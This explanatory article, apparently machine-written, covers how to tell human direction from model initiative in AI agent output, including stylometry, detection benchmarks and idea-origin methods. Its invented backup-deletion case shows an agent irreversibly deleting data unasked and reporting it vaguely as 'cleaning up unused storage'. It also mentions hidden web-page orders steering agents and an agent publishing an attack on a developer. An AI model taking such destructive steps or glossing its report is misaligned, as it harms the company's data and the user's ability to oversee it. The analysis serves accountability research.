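# Telling human direction from model initiative in the output of AI agents

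## What does it mean for an agent's output to come from the human or from the model?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Someone gives it an assignment, often only a sentence or two long, and the agent searches, writes files, runs programs and sends messages. The model writes nearly all the text along the way, but some of what it does closely follows a person's wishes, and some may come from a choice that no person voiced. Telling the two apart is a problem of attribution. Direction is the goals, requirements, approvals and standing rules that a person contributes. Initiative is a goal, requirement or action that the model introduced and no person asked for.

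Agents are designed to leave the model room for initiative. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as one in which a human specifies the end goal and the system forms the sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and the car chooses the route. Users often cannot specify every detail of a task in advance, so an agent that needed them to would be of little use. But the shorter the instruction, the more details the model has to fill in, and the person might not have chosen the same ones.

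Both an operator and a user can direct an agent. The operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can instruct it, and the user gives it tasks in a particular session. They may be the same person. Operators mostly direct the agent through standing instructions, which it reads in every session. These include system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) and files describing the agent's personality. The transcript of a run records, in order, the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls (commands to outside programs) and their results.

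The most obvious reason to separate the human's contribution from the model's is to assign blame. If an agent wipes a company's data, blame depends on whether a person ordered the deletion, set up an agent that was likely to do it, or had no reason to expect it. The same question arose when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software developer after its code was rejected. According to The Decoder, the agent's operator denied having commissioned the post or read it beforehand.

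The problem also arises when assigning credit. A peer reviewer may use a model to polish objections she worked out herself, or may submit a model's objections that she could not defend. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that rules about whether someone "used AI" treat these cases alike. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on language models, then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to violate it. Ye objects that organisers who detect a model's involvement still learn little about which judgments the reviewer handed over to it.

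Safety testers have a third reason to ask where an agent's action came from. If an agent deletes files because it was told to, that is mainly evidence about whoever gave the order. If it deletes them unprompted, the fault probably lies in the model, and other operators can expect the same problem. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's intentions.

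People's own accounts of who directed an agent's output may be unreliable, because they have reasons to shade the answer. An operator facing blame gains by saying the agent acted alone, while a worker hoping for credit gains by claiming to have directed it, or by keeping quiet. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews with professionals about AI at work. It counted 822 cases in which people used AI in ways that hid, or let it hide, how much effort, attention or uncertainty lay behind their work, and 50 in which they resisted this. The exact counts deserve some caution, because a language model did most of the coding and the interviewees came from crowdwork platforms, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain despite considerable error.

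### Four levels at which the source can differ

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) describes two hypothetical students. One types every word of an essay, but a model proposed the thesis and rearranged the key paragraphs. The other sets every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and leaves only the wording to the model. A test of writing style would attribute the first essay to the human and the second to the model, which is correct about the wording but badly misleading about who shaped each essay.

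For an agent, four things need separate labels. The wording is the choice of words, code or commands. The idea is the content behind them, such as a thesis, a method or a requirement for the result. The decision to act is the choice to carry out an idea, and the overall goal is the purpose of the activity. Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between a desired outcome and the small, checkable requirements attached to it. Their scoring method, CoTrace, traces these requirements back to individual turns of a dialogue.

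The sociologist Goffman (1981) made an earlier version of this division in *Forms of Talk*, where he split the "speaker" into three roles. The animator produces the utterance, as a mouth or a loudspeaker does. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary talk one person usually fills all three roles. Van Nuenen and colleagues give the example of a press secretary, who animates words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office, and whose podium and seal show the audience that the roles are split. An email drafted by a model gives its reader no such signal.

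The scheme needs two changes to fit agents. Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words, so a single role covers idea and wording, the two things that most often have different sources in an agent's output. His roles also describe utterances, whereas an agent deletes files and spends money, and someone or something must have decided on those actions. The principal is useful because it identifies who is committed to an output, who need not be whoever originated it. Ye makes the same point about the reviewer, who may adopt a model-generated criticism if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. The judgment is then hers, although the criticism originated with the model.

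Asking "why" repeatedly can trace an act to the intention behind it, which makes the line between decision and goal easier to see. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, applies this method, from the philosopher G.E.M. Anscombe, to AI. Ask a man why he is moving his pencil, and he says he is drawing a robot. Ask why he is drawing a robot, and he gives a further aim. If an AI tool shaded the robot's arm, he may be able to explain why he wanted a drawing but not why the arm is shaded. This is normal with agents. The person can usually explain the broader aims, but there may be no human intention behind the more specific steps.

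*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) followed 22 adults who chatted with a companion bot for a month. It divides control of the conversation into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation (setting boundaries). The human, the AI or both could hold each kind of control, and the study found that control shifted from turn to turn. Its evidence concerns how people experienced a chat, not who caused an action such as a deletion, but the idea that control can be shared also applies to agents. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades text on a six-step scale, from fully human-authored to produced by a structured multi-step pipeline. Most agent output would fall at or near the pipeline end regardless of who directed it, so the grade can't distinguish human direction from model initiative.

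### An invented case: the deleted backups

Suppose a company runs an agent that manages its cloud computing account. The operator, an engineer, wrote the standing instructions months ago. The user works in finance and has never seen them. The run has eight steps, each shown with its most likely source at the four levels.

| Step | What happens | Wording | Idea | Decision to act | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
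| 1 | The standing instructions include "be bold, don't ask" | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator: an agent that works without supervision |
| 2 | The user asks for a 20% cut in cloud costs | User | User | User | User: a lower bill |
| 3 | The agent queries the billing tool, which returns a monthly total of $40,000, including $3,000 for idle test servers and $6,000 for backups older than 90 days | Model (query); tool (figures) | Model | Model | User |
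| 4 | The agent searches the web and opens a page of tips, one of which is to delete backups after 90 days | Model (query); web page (tip) | Model (search); web page (tip) | Model | User |
| 5 | The agent writes a plan: switch off the idle servers, delete the old backups | Model | Disputable: model, web page or tool | Model | User |
| 6 | The agent switches off the idle servers | Model | Model, from the billing figures | Model, within the user's request | User |
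| 7 | The agent deletes the old backups, which nobody can now restore | Model | Disputable: model or web page | Disputable: model or operator | Disputable: user, or a misreading of the user |
| 8 | The agent reports a saving of 22.5% from "switching off idle servers and cleaning up unused storage" | Model | Model | Disputable: model, or the user's implied wish for a report | Disputable: to inform the user, or to make the result look good |

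The wording column is almost free of doubt, and it settles very little. Nearly all the trouble sits in step 7.

The operator could be held responsible for the decision because "don't ask" removed the only chance for a human to object. In Yun and colleagues' terms, the instruction is a delimitation, which widens what the agent may do alone but leaves the choice of action open. The model could be held responsible because that choice was open and nobody mentioned backups. Without asking, the agent could still have chosen something reversible, such as moving the files to cheaper storage, or stopped at the idle servers and reported a saving of 7.5%. OpenAI's guidance to its models favours reversible approaches and actions proportionate to the objective. The label "model" seems better, with the operator as a contributor, but a reasonable person could conclude the opposite.

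The idea is no easier to attribute. It appeared first on the web page, but the model ran the search, picked that tip from among others and applied it to a company whose record-keeping duties it had not checked. The user also contributed by setting a target of 20%, which means cutting $8,000 when the idle servers account for only $3,000. A target that the harmless measures cannot reach pushes the model towards harmful ones, even if the person who set it never thought of them. The target did not force this choice, however, because the model had not examined another $31,000 of spending.

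Even the goal is open to argument. The user asked for a lower bill and surely also wanted to keep the company's data safe, a requirement too obvious to state. If the goal includes that requirement, the deletion defeats it; otherwise, the deletion serves it.

Part of the disagreement arises because "come from" has several meanings. It can refer to who or what introduced something first, which for the deletion was the web page. It can also refer to what the result depended on. That might include the line "don't ask" if the agent would otherwise have checked with the user, but only a rerun without the line would show this. Or it can refer to who endorses the act, and so far nobody has endorsed the deletion. The answer also depends on how the act is described, since the user initiated "cutting costs" but not "deleting these particular files".

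### Sources that are neither the human nor the model

The tip about backups is one of many inputs that fit neither side of a human-or-model split. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators and users. The model should treat instructions from any other source, including other people in the conversation, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs, as information rather than commands. If the web page had contained a hidden order to delete backups and the agent had obeyed, a human with no authority over the agent would have steered it. It would then be false, or at best half true, to say either that the operator directed the deletion or that the model initiated it.

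The record is also harder to interpret when one agent splits a job into parts and sends each to a subagent. Anthropic treats the first agent as the subagents' operator or user, because roles depend on position in the conversation, not on what kind of entity holds it. A message from the user may therefore not have been written by a person. If a coordinating agent had sent the request for a 20% cut, the subagent's transcript could look exactly the same.

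The developer's training is the hardest source to see because it doesn't appear in the transcript. OpenAI describes its defaults as the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has specified a preference, and much of what an agent does is fill gaps with such guesses. So "the model's initiative" partly means dispositions that a company's training produced, on purpose or by accident. A court or an employer that hears the deletion was the model's own learns that nobody in the session asked for it, but the developer may still have to answer for it.

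### What the investigator has to work with

How much of the four columns anyone can fill in depends on whether they can see the run's full transcript, a partial record of it, or only the output.

With the full transcript, an investigator can check all eight steps and confirm that no instruction in the run mentioned backups. Reading it may be slow. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts by agents at hacking exercises, many of which left transcripts as long as a novel. The transcript also omits anything that happened outside the run, such as a phone call in which the engineer told a colleague that the old backups could be deleted.

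After an incident, most people probably have only a partial record. The finance worker has the request and the closing report. Anthropic notes that users may be unable to see an operator's instructions, so to the worker the deletion looks like entirely the model's initiative. The cloud provider has a log of commands with times and an account name, but no reasons for the commands. Each partial record rules out some explanations. For example, a reader can tell from the user's messages that the user didn't order the deletion, but not what part the operator played.

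Someone who has only the output can read the report and see that the files are missing. If the user had typed "delete the old backups" at step 2, the agent could have run the same command and produced the same report, word for word. The output would then be the same whether or not the user had asked for the deletion, so no analysis of the output could tell the two cases apart. Methods that use only the output depend on human direction and model initiative producing different outputs.

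Three measures describe how well a method performs. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, for instance the share of human-ordered deletions it attributes to the model. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

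Suppose that agents given the request for a 20% cut delete backups in 60% of runs when their instructions include "don't ask" and in 20% when they do not. For an investigator who cannot see the instructions, the deletion is evidence that they included that line, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If only one operator in ten writes such a line, the deletion raises the odds that this operator wrote it from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of only 25%.

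## How well can writing style identify who worded a text?

A transcript labels every message with its sender, so the wording column in the backup case was easy to fill in. Someone who has only a report, a forum post or a file has to infer from the text who chose the words. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, is much older than language models, and investigators now have three broad ways to do it: count common words, measure how predictable the text is to a language model, or ask a language model who wrote it. The best methods now make very few mistakes on a long text with one writer, but they do much worse on short passages and on text that a person and a model have both worked on.

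### Counting common words

The best-known measure is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It compares how often a disputed text and each candidate's known writing use very common words such as "the", "of" and "but". These words depend little on the topic, and writers struggle to control their use consistently, as *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) points out. Someone who writes about a new subject or tries to imitate someone else may still use them at the usual rate.

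To compute Delta, as *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* sets out, an investigator takes the gap between two texts' z-scores for each word on a list, ignores its sign and averages the gaps. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's rate for a word lies above or below the average in a reference collection. For a disputed text T, a candidate A and a list of n words:

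Δ(T, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(T) − zᵢ(A)|

zᵢ = (rate of word i in the text − mean rate in the collection) ÷ standard deviation in the collection

Suppose either an engineer or a colleague wrote an unsigned manual. The invented rates below are uses per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Collection mean | Standard deviation | Manual | Engineer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (+0.5) | 70 (+1.0) | 50 (−1.0) |
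| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 30 (0.0) | 20 (−2.0) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 7 (+1.0) | 8 (+1.5) | 4 (−0.5) |

The manual's z-scores differ from the engineer's by 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so her Delta is 2.0 ÷ 3, or 0.67. They differ from the colleague's by 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which gives 1.33. The engineer's lower Delta suggests that she worded the manual. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps "the" from dominating the result. The manual and the colleague's writing differ by 15 uses of "the" and only 3 of "but", yet each word adds 1.5 to the total.

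Real analyses use far more words, usually between 50 and 500 according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) tested Delta and several variants on English, French and German novels and on 639 Russian works by 89 authors. The two best variants worked well with 500 to 2,000 words. The Russian works also tended to cluster by when they were written, so a low Delta may reflect a shared period rather than a shared author. The choice of reference collection also affects Delta, because it sets the means and standard deviations.

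Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. *Is Luke the Author* turns the distances into probabilities by giving each candidate a weight of e^(−cΔ), where c is a constant, and dividing each weight by their sum. The same word counts give the engineer a probability of 66% with c = 1 and 88% with c = 3. The two candidates' probabilities always add up to 100%, so the method assigns no probability to a third person who might have written the manual.

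### Measuring how predictable the text is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Text from a model therefore tends to consist of tokens to which a similar model would give a high probability, and one family of detectors uses this to identify model-written text.

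Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, describe how the detector Fast-DetectGPT scores a text. At each position, a scoring model estimates the probability of the actual token given the text before it. The detector takes the logarithm of that probability and subtracts the average log-probability of tokens drawn from the scoring model at the same position. It adds up these differences over the whole text, and a high total suggests that a model wrote it.

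For example, suppose the text so far is "The agent deleted the old", and the scoring model gives "backups" a probability of 60%, "files" 30% and "ledgers" 10%. The average log-probability of a word drawn from this distribution is −0.90. If the next word is "backups", its log-probability is −0.51, which is 0.39 above the average. If it is "ledgers", its log-probability is −2.30, which is 1.40 below the average. Subtracting the average adjusts for places where each word has a low probability because many words would fit.

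A person might well have written "backups" too, so a single token is almost no evidence of who worded a text. The evidence builds up only over many tokens.

Predictability can also distinguish one writer from another. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models from scratch, each on one author's books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. However, it needs a lot of writing from each candidate, and few people who operate agents have published several novels.

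### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

Until recently, researchers regarded simply asking a chatbot whether a text was AI-written as a poor method. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, show that it now works about as well as specialised detectors. They gave each model a single text and a short prompt, with no web access, tools, list of candidates or writing samples. The models had to judge the prose and the ideas separately. (How they did on ideas is a matter for the next section.)

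The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. The table gives the percentage of documents whose prose each system labelled correctly. Pangram 4.1 is a commercial detector trained on human and AI texts.

| Prose and ideas | Documents | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose, human ideas | 11,689 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
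| Human prose, AI ideas | 50 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| AI prose, AI ideas | 16,149 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| AI prose, human ideas | 8,539 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 81.3 | not scored |

The last row is lower partly because the datasets count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, so "human" is a defensible answer for those texts. Pangram defines AI prose differently, so the researchers did not score it on these documents.

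False positives were very rare. Of 9,687 English documents known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles published after the models' release. Those articles count as human only because Pangram labelled them so, and newer models may have written some of them. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, so the study is not a fully independent test of that detector.

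Models have improved quickly. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) labelled 55% of the prose correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) labelled 94% correctly.

Besides style, Opus 5.5 sometimes relied on dates, arguing that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were widespread. When it used this argument on human texts that a model had reworded, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. An old date shows when someone had the ideas, but a model may have reworded the text later.

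### Which laboratory's model?

Desai and colleagues also had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five frontier models to identify where each text came from. Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 58.8% and 0.2%, because it mostly answered "OpenAI".

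Some of the mistakes were consistent. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. The researchers suggest distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and it acquires that model's style. This is plausible for Kimi K3, because the detectors noted the same dry wit in its texts as in Claude's, and Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts from the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. Most other open-weight models that the detectors mistook for Claude showed few of its traits, so the detector had probably failed to recognise the writer and defaulted to a familiar name.

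An answer of "Claude" from Fable 5.2 barely helps an investigator decide between Claude and Kimi K3. If Fable 5.2 gives that answer for almost all of Claude's texts and for at least 89% of Kimi K3's, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so style will rarely show which release an operator was running.

### Which person?

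Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous ICML 2020 reviews, whose authorship had never been public. It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more. On 2,000 of the ICML reviews, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

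These successes depend heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. On Reddit, accuracy was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year and 2% for those with none. This method probably can't identify an engineer who has published nothing under her own name, unless investigators can supply samples of her writing.

Even with samples of a person's writing, a model can still misjudge which other texts are theirs. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-4.1, an older model, five or ten articles by a journalist and asked which articles in a test set were by the same person. The journalist had written half of the test set. The agent was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a method finds with the share of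 its picks that are right. Its F1 was 0.62 with five samples and 0.65 with ten, while two simpler methods scored about 0.5. Newer models may do better with the same samples.

It is also unclear how much models rely on style when they name an author. In a test on 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named an author of 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract it reached 53%, and with the full text, when they asked who had written the paper, 76%. Knowing who works on what accounts for much of the result. The full text adds evidence of style, but it also adds more content. Someone trying to establish who typed an instruction needs to know whether the identification rests on style or subject knowledge, because a colleague could know what the engineer knows about the backup system but write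 differently.

### Texts that a person and a model both wrote

So far each document has had a single label, but a person may draft a page, let a model rewrite two paragraphs and then correct one of them by hand. For such a page, it is more useful to know which words came from the person and which came from the model.

Lu and colleagues tried to identify who worded a text token by token. Detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT score each token before adding up the scores. Individually, these scores were close to guessing, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.61 across three sets of texts. The researchers therefore replaced each score with a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, giving nearer tokens more weight and adapting the width of the window to the text. On human passages that three commercial models had continued at intervals, the averaged scores had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.89.

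The AUC fell to 0.765 on text from real collaboration, though this was still the best result among the seven methods compared. The text came from the CoAuthor dataset, which holds 1,445 stories and essays by 63 volunteers who could accept, reject or revise suggestions from GPT-3 as they wrote. A detector trained on artificial mixtures scored 0.491, no better than guessing, so accuracy measured only on artificial mixtures may not carry over to real collaboration.

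The averaging also shows why short passages are hard. Lu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the averaged score, which in simplified notation is:

mean squared error ≤ g²w² + 2κσ²/n

Here g is the gap between the average scores of AI and human tokens, and w is the share of the window's weight that falls on the wrong writer's tokens. The noise in a single score is σ², κ reflects how strongly neighbouring scores are correlated, and n is the effective number of tokens in the average. Suppose a model inserted five tokens into a human paragraph. An equally weighted window of 15 tokens centred on the insertion includes ten human tokens, so w is two thirds and the average mostly reflects the person's writing. Cutting the window to five tokens reduces w to zero but triples the second term. No window width can both exclude the human tokens and keep the noise low, because the model wrote only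 five tokens.

Length matters for whole documents too. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000, although the groups were small (29 and 30 stories). Word frequencies are also less reliable in short texts. In a 200-word message, "but" may appear once or not at all, and one extra use changes its rate by 5 per 1,000 words, which would be two and a half standard deviations in the manual example.

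### A text that a model takes over by stages

Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, present OpAI-Bench, which starts from 15,722 human-written student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. Models revised each text eight times, raising the share of sentences they had edited from 0% to 15%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Each round applied one kind of edit, such as polishing, paraphrasing, compressing or expanding, to the result of the previous round.

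The researchers conclude that intermediate mixtures of human and AI text are often harder to detect than either the human original or the heavily revised version. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to mark the AI-revised sentences in essays, its F1 rose to 0.66 at 40% AI coverage, fell to 0.53 at 50% and rose again to 0.82 at 75%.

However, the models had also compressed the 50% version. When the researchers varied the coverage and kept the type of edit fixed, there was no general collapse at 50%. Compression was usually harder to detect than paraphrase or expansion at the same coverage, probably because it mostly removes words and leaves few that the model chose. The dip also shrank when they edited each version directly from the original instead of revising a revision. Nor was the 50% version always the hardest. On government reports, Haiku labelled 96% of sentences correctly in the untouched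 originals, 48% at half coverage and 31% when the model had revised everything.

For whole documents, the benchmark shows that a score can mislead without a false positive rate beside it. Fast-DetectGPT reached an F1 of 0.61 on government reports with only 15% of their sentences revised, but it flagged 42% of the untouched originals, almost as high a share as the 44% of revised reports it flagged. It flagged only 19% of the reports in which a model had revised every sentence, so on these documents a flag was, if anything, evidence that a person had written the text. Detectors that the researchers trained on sentences from the benchmark were generally steadier, though their performance still varied with the subject area and the model that had done the editing.

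Finding the exact edited passage was even harder. GigaCheck, a detector that marks spans of text, scored an F1 of 0.08 on essays at 15% coverage and 0.67 at 100%. On news articles, its F1 never exceeded 0.24. Its high accuracy on the early versions is weak evidence that it can find edits, because a method that labels everything human will be right most of the time when most of the text is human.

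Both light and heavy editing make it harder to identify who worded a text. A light edit leaves few of the model's words to detect. If a model changes 2% of a 500-word page, it chose only about ten of the words. OpAI-Bench labels every word of a revised sentence as AI, including words the model left alone, so some of the misses it counts are really disagreements about labels. Heavy rewriting removes the person's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal stories changed the use of function words, which Delta counts. Even with the model that preserved the most, more than 85% of the rewritten texts could no longer be matched to their originals by style. A page's final style may therefore point only to the model even if a person wrote the whole first draft.

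### Why wording does not reveal direction

The sender labels in an agent's transcript are enough to answer most questions about who worded a text, without stylometry. An employer or a court usually wants to know who asked for a step, which better detection of wording cannot show.

The closing report in the backup case could read the same whether or not the user had ordered the deletion. Even a perfect detector would attribute the wording to the model in both cases, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that the user ordered the deletion.

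Peer reviews offer some evidence of how much harder it is to identify a person when a model has worded their text. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 signed reviews from journals, of which Pangram labelled 770 as AI-generated. The frontier models identified the reviewer in only 1–4% of these, while Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer in 28% of the rest. The two groups of reviewers may differ in how well known they are, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Some of the reviewers who used a model may still have told it precisely what to object to.

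Human prose doesn't show that a person came up with the ideas, either. Opus 5.5 correctly labelled the prose as human in all 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas.

An operator can shape an agent's style by telling it to be curt or to write as she does. Curt sentences in the closing report would therefore be evidence that somebody asked for curtness, but they would have no bearing on whether anybody asked for the deletion. An unusual phrase that passes from an instruction into the output is slightly better evidence, since it suggests that the model had read the instruction. But making that comparison requires seeing the instruction, and anyone who can see it can also read what it asked for.

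### Where style still helps

Writing style can help identify who wrote a text when the transcript's labels don't. When an agent opens a file, the transcript labels the contents as a tool result, which records how the text entered the run but not who wrote it. If someone pasted a page of company policy into the file, its style may show that a human wrote it, and the investigator then knows to look for whoever put it there.

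Standing instructions raise a similar problem when an agent can edit them. A line in a personality file may come from the operator or from the model in an earlier session. A detector may give a useful answer about which of them rewrote a whole page, but not about who wrote "be bold, don't ask", because four words are too few for any of the methods. Short lines like this can matter most to how an agent behaves. A record of who saved each version of the file would be much better evidence than writing style.

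The same difficulty affects requests to a subagent. The style of a full page of specifications might show that a coordinating agent wrote it rather than a person, but the style of a single sentence asking for a 20% cut in costs probably would not.

Writing style is most promising for detecting a person posting through an agent's account, because the question is only whether a human or a model wrote a complete text. In the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 99.0% of fully human documents and 1.1% of fully AI documents as human prose, so a "human" label has a likelihood ratio of about 90. If a person wrote one in a hundred of the account's posts, that label raises the probability that a post is human from 1% to about 48%. This justifies checking the login records but does not prove that a person wrote the post. The documents in that test averaged 751 words, and a detector would presumably do worse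 on a two-line reply.

Style can also help identify which model wrote a text in a system that uses several. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had models from four commercial families analyse political statements under the same instructions, with direct clues to their identity removed. A small classifier trained on such analyses sorted them into the four families, plus a fifth class for unfamiliar models, with an F1 of 0.98 on new statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71 without examples and close to 1 with 40 labelled examples. These scores probably depend on the narrow setting, in which every model did the same task in the same format. The method also doesn't help if two operators run the same model, since both agents would start with the same style.

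### Code, commands and long transcripts

Much of what an agent produces isn't prose. A command that deletes a folder consists of the program's name, an option or two and the folder's path. The computer accepts little variation, so a person and a model deleting the same folder will often type the same characters. The command has no function words for Delta to count, and its predictable tokens add little to a probability score. If the scoring model gives the next token a probability of 99% and one alternative 1%, the expected token adds only about 0.05 to the score, compared with 0.39 for "backups" in the earlier example.

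Longer programs can show more of a writer's habits, such as how they name variables, word comments and divide up the work. Dietrich cites an experiment by Bisztray and colleagues in which a trained classifier identified which of five language models had written a piece of code with 95.4% accuracy. The classifier only had to choose among five known models, so the result doesn't show how well the same method would find a few lines that an engineer had changed by hand. The results for short spans of prose suggest it might do poorly. Many teams also run automatic formatters, which remove most differences in layout.

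None of the experiments described here tested the full transcript of a long agent run. Dietrich's texts come closest, because a system of several agents produced them, but they are short prose analyses. Desai and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Bsharat and colleagues all used essays, articles, stories and similar documents. A transcript's length ought to help, but much of it may be commands, error messages and pages the agent copied from elsewhere, and the model's own prose appears in short pieces between them. An accuracy of 99% on complete documents therefore should not be assumed to hold for transcripts until someone has tested it on them.

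## Can the origin of an idea be detected when the model chose the words?

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that the detector Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller answered, "Of course I used AI." The editor of the opinion pages defended the piece as its author's original argument and genuine opinion, though he produced no drafts or chat logs. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEALENS* that Pangram's result concerns who wrote the words, while the editor's defence depends on who had the ideas.

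The reader of an agent's report faces the same problem, because the model chose nearly all of the words. Some researchers reduce a text to its content and test whether that content resembles a model's. This method can often detect a detailed human plan behind a model's prose, but a short request usually leaves little to detect. Other researchers try to recover the prompt from the output. This produces a plausible request, which may not be the one that somebody typed.

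### Splitting a text into content and expression

Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Decoupling Content and Expression* that rewording a text changes its surface much more than its content. They built a dataset, HART, from equal numbers of four kinds of text: human writing, human writing that a model had polished or restructured, model writing, and model writing altered to sound more human. The test closest to detecting the origin of ideas is to separate texts with human content from texts with AI content, regardless of any later rewording.

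The researchers tried two ways of isolating content and expression, both by prompting GPT-4o. Extraction lists a text's main points or its characteristic phrases. Neutralisation rewrites the whole text, either simplifying it to keep only the content or changing the subject to keep only the expression. In their example, Jane finds a stray puppy in a park, reads its collar tag and returns it to a grateful owner. The content version is one plain sentence summarising these events. In the expression version, Alex strolls through a garden and finds a kitten, in sentences structured like the originals. Neutralisation generally worked better because it kept more detail. However, the unaltered original was the best guide to expression, so the final method uses it alongside the simplified text for content.

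Fast-DetectGPT, the predictability measure described earlier, then scores each version. A text that a person planned and a model polished should have predictable wording but less predictable content. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of the two scores indicate AI content. On another benchmark, ten examples were enough for the classifier to beat the best single score, and about 200 gave the full benefit.

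On HART's English texts, the score of the original text alone recognised AI content with an AUC of 0.711. The content score alone reached 0.798, and the two together reached 0.855. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of texts with human content, the share of AI content that the method caught rose from 47% to 59%. A flag is therefore about 12 times as likely on a text with AI content as on one with human content, which makes it useful evidence but well short of proof. The gain varied by genre, with the AUC rising from 0.718 to 0.915 on introductions to scientific papers but only from 0.734 to 0.785 on student essays.

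The content score still depends partly on wording, because GPT-4o writes the simplified version. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers used the weaker GPT-3.5 instead. Content and wording are also hard to separate in some texts. Much of a poem's meaning, for example, lies in its phrasing, so simplifying it loses part of the content.

### How IdeaLens judges ideas

IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues built, discards far more of the wording. They define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, its events and how it is organised. A Gemini model first assigns the document to one of eight formats, such as news article or personal blog, and then writes an outline. Each item has a role, such as "Event Account" or "Recommendation", and a short description of its content. The outline of Druckenmiller's op-ed had 17 items.

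Outlines can carry over an author's phrases, so the researchers had a Gemini model paraphrase the training outlines without access to the documents. Fewer than 1% of the five-word sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the originals. The researchers then trained a language model to predict from the outline alone whether a person or an AI had written the document.

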